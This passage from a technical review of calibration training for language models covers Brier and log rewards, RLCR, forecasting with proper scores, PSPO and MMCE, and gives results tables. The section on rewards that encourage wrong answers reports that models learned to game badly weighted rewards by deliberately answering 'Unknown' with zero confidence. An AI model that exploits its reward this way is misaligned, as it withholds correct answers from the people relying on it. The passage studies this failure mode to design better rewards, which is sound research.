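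Gemma2-2B is also hard to explain. It has a vocabulary of 256,000 and a hidden size of only 2,304, yet it had by far the highest ECE on MMLU after ordinary tuning and gained the most from smoothing. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this to soft-capping, which limits Gemma2's logits to a fixed range. But smaller logits should make extreme confidence harder to reach.

Smoothing also takes a lot of memory when the vocabulary is large, because the loss depends on every logit. For Gemma2-2B and 8,192 tokens, a standard implementation needed 28,000 MB to compute the loss and its gradients. Huang, Lu and Zeng wrote an implementation that processes the logits in blocks and needs 1,164 MB.

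### The Brier score as a reward

Developers commonly train language models to reason by rewarding correct answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0. Suppose option A is right with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.4. A model that samples A 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and one that always picks A gets 0.6. The reward therefore favours putting all probability on the likelier answer. It also doesn't depend on any confidence the model states, so training doesn't encourage the model to report doubt. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher average reward than "I don't know", which scores 0.

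Subtracting the option's probability from the reward changes this. *Narrow Decision Models* analyses the case in which the model samples option a with probability p_a and receives c_a − p_a, where c_a is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning weights the gradient of log p_a by the reward, treated as a constant, so the expected update is

Σ_a p_a (c_a − p_a) ∇log p_a = Σ_a (c_a − p_a) ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ_a (p_a − c_a)²

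This is half the negative gradient of the Brier loss. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that sampling is useful when the only feedback is whether the chosen option was right. If the right option is known, the Brier loss gives the same update without the sampling noise.

*SanSi* (2026) compares a reward of this type with a supervised loss on a model that chooses among options. Averaged over three training runs, the reward gave an ECE of 0.076 and an accuracy of 71.7%, while the supervised loss gave an ECE of 0.093 and an accuracy of 72.0%. ECE was lower with the reward in every run, but in one run the difference was only 0.006.

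For stated confidence, the best-known method is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term vanishes when q = p, so for any given answer the model does best to report the actual probability that the answer is correct. The remaining term, p², is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. In theory, therefore, the calibration term does not reduce accuracy.

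*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) also relates the RLCR reward to how a user decides which answers to accept. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if its confidence reaches a threshold t, gaining 1 − t if the accepted answer is right and losing t if it is wrong. The RLCR reward is twice this user's score averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

### What RLCR achieved

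Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, to reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and then state a confidence. One version learned from 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create real uncertainty, the researchers removed neither, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, in equal shares. They compared RLCR with a correctness-only reward, and with separate models trained to judge that model's answers:

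| Source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, answer-token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Separate classifier, cross-entropy | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
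| Separate classifier, Brier loss | 63.0% | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

After training on correctness alone, the model must have claimed near-certainty almost every time, because its ECE and Brier score both equal its error rate of 37%. Its AUROC of 0.50 means the stated confidences contained no information about which answers were right. Post-hoc scaling could therefore have corrected the average confidence but not the ranking of answers. The best correction would replace every confidence with 0.63, for a Brier score of 0.23. RLCR's Brier score is slightly better at 0.21, and its AUROC of 0.69 means its confidences are better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

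The answer-token probability is a stronger baseline than its ECE suggests. It ranked answers better than any other method on HotpotQA, and a correction fitted on held-out questions, which Damani and colleagues did not include in their comparison, could have removed much of its calibration error. On mathematics, however, its AUROC was only 0.52, so rescaling would not have made it useful there.

In the mathematics version, trained on 15,000 problems, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with accuracy almost unchanged (72.7% against 72.9%). The separate classifiers also reached an ECE of 0.10 and ranked answers better. A short supervised warm-up before RLCR lowered ECE to 0.08, but accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the warm-up.

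The two classifiers allow a direct comparison of cross-entropy with the Brier loss, and neither loss was consistently better. On unfamiliar datasets, cross-entropy gave a lower ECE after training on HotpotQA (0.24 against 0.33), while the Brier loss gave a lower ECE after training on mathematics (0.27 against 0.33).

Most of RLCR's improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis of uncertainty. Asking the model trained for correctness to write the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still reached 0.09 without the analysis, using fewer than half as many tokens. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration on other datasets remained poor in absolute terms. The model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

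RLCR also doesn't work automatically. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several attempts to train Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with a similar reward. In the longest run, which lasted 437 training steps, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The paper cautions that these runs were lightly tuned. One possible reason for the failure is that the incentive to state accurate confidence is small. If 77% of answers are right, stating 0.92 instead of 0.77 lowers the expected reward by only 0.0225. By comparison, at a stated confidence of 0.92, a right answer gets a reward 1.84 higher than a wrong one.

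### Rewards that encourage wrong answers

The correctness term in RLCR is essential. On the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns a perfect score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out when such cheating pays. If the Brier term has weight k, an honest model's expected reward is

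p − k p(1 − p)

With a Brier penalty of weight k = 1, the expected reward is p², which is never negative. With k = 2 it is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half, so on hard questions the model does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns zero. A log reward of weight 1 is worse because its expected value is negative whenever p is below about 0.65. A proper reward of this kind avoids the problem if, and only if, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at a confidence near 0.

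They trained Qwen2.5-3B with these rewards. On their version of HotpotQA, accuracy by difficulty was:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + Brier, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

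As the theory predicts, the relative loss was largest on hard questions. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But training did not always find the cheating strategy. With a Brier weight of 2, accuracy fell to almost zero on the mathematics dataset DeepMath-103K but barely changed on another, BigMath, even for hard problems where cheating would have scored better.

The log score is usable if its weight is small enough. With a weight of about 0.19, cheating increases the reward only when p is below roughly 0.005, and the model was as accurate as the correctness-only model. Tan and colleagues also obtained well-calibrated confidence on BigMath with the RLCR reward, so the failure on Qwen3-14B is not the general rule.

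### Forecasting with five proper rewards

In forecasting, a model cannot raise its reward by influencing whether the event happens, so a proper score can serve as the whole reward. Turtel and colleagues compared five proper scores in this setting on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They gave the model news summaries from before a cutoff date, and it output the probability of a later event, such as a ceasefire by a given day. They trained it on 7,076 resolved questions and tested it on another 965, with five forecasts for each.

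The log and Brier rewards are the log and Brier scores with the sign reversed. The spherical reward divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the length of the vector (p, 1 − p). Of the two beta-family rewards, Beta(2,8) concentrates on errors at low probabilities and Beta(8,8) on errors at probabilities near one half.

| Reward | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.110 | 0.1861 | 0.725 |
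| Log | 0.043 | 0.1653 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.1648 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.1680 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.045 | 0.1677 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 0.1731 | 0.737 |

All five rewards improved the forecasts, and the log and Brier rewards improved the Brier score by almost the same amount. Beta(8,8) hardly reduced ECE, perhaps because it gives little weight to errors at low probabilities and only 28.5% of the test events happened.

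Turtel and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds for each reward, log and Brier. Average ECE was 0.043 for log and 0.066 for Brier, average Brier scores were 0.1651 and 0.1662, and AUC was 0.7395 for both. The Brier reward's advantage in Brier score and AUC in the first comparison was therefore probably due to chance. The log reward's lower ECE is better supported, although its worst run had a higher ECE (0.063) than the best Brier run (0.059).

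Turtel and colleagues altered the standard log reward slightly in this experiment by clipping all probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, which limits the penalty for a confident mistake to about 6.9. They also used the same learning rate and other settings for every reward. A small error in a forecast is penalized at least twice as much under the log score as under the Brier score, so the shared settings may have suited one better than the other. They list the shared settings as a limitation, along with the use of one model and one dataset. Response length also varied about sevenfold between rewards, so the models did not receive equal computation.

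Simple recalibration might have achieved much of the improvement. Mean squared calibration error is at least the square of the ECE, so an ECE of 0.110 means that calibration error contributed at least about 0.012 to the original model's Brier score. The best reward lowered that score by 0.021. The reported results don't include the natural comparison, which is post-hoc scaling fitted on the training questions.

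### Scoring the whole distribution of answers

A model that answers the same question many times produces a distribution of answers, whether or not it states a confidence. Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, applies the Brier score to that distribution. Let s(a) be the share of sampled responses that give answer a, and a* the correct answer. The usual correctness reward maximises s(a*), which splits exactly into two parts:

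s(a*) = ½ [2 s(a*) − Σ_a s(a)²] + ½ Σ_a s(a)²

The bracketed expression equals 1 minus the multi-class Brier loss. The last term is half the probability that two responses agree, so it grows whenever answers become more concentrated, even on a wrong answer.

Suppose a model cannot tell a set of problems apart, and the answer is A for 70% of them and B for the rest. The correctness reward is highest when the model always answers A, but then it never samples B and has no right answers to learn from on the other 30%. The Brier score is highest when the model answers A 70% of the time.

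Fan found signs of this concentration in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, after 150 steps of ordinary training on correctness. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, the accuracy of single responses rose from 38.8% to 51.4%. But the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed at 83.6%, and on harder competition problems it fell from 56.7% to 53.7%.

Fan's remedy, proper scoring policy optimisation (PSPO), sets each response's reward to its correctness minus the share of the other sampled responses that give the same answer. This is the option reward c_a − p_a, with p_a estimated by counting. The standard algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, which brings back part of the concentration term, with a weight of 1/7 for groups of eight, so PSPO rescales the counts to remove it. Near the end of training, PSPO gradually restores the full correctness reward.

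Fan has tested PSPO only in simulation so far. In one simulated setting, the model learns to concentrate its answers ten times faster than it learns to distinguish problems:

| Training | Single-response accuracy | Solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correctness reward | 76.9% | 86.6% |
| Brier score throughout | 72.3% | 97.8% |
| Brier score, then correctness restored | 75.4% | 95.8% |

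The simulation has the imbalance that makes PSPO useful built into it. It is not yet known whether large models have the same imbalance, and tests on them are under way. PSPO also needs answers that a program can sort into groups, which rules out most free-form writing. PSPO complements RLCR because a model could spread its sampled answers correctly and still state the wrong confidence in each.

### MMCE and other kernel penalties

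No published study seems to have tested MMCE, or any other kernel penalty, on a large language model. The closest evidence comes from ordinary text classifiers, such as the small networks that Huang trained on 20 Newsgroups. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) rejects MMCE as too computationally demanding for large pre-trained models.

MMCE's pairwise comparisons should be manageable in language-model training. Comparing every pair among 8,192 token predictions takes about 67 million kernel values, while the logits for those predictions, with a vocabulary of 256,000, number about 2.1 billion. A likelier obstacle is that fine-tuning often uses small batches, on which MMCE estimates are noisy and biased. It is also unclear which kind of confidence MMCE should be applied to. Applying it to next-token confidence would not directly calibrate answers,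 and applying it to stated confidence would require turning it into a reward that depends on other responses in the batch.

One reward for language models resembles the batch-average penalties used on medical images. Tan and colleagues describe it as the negative absolute difference between stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, and note that it is not a proper scoring rule.
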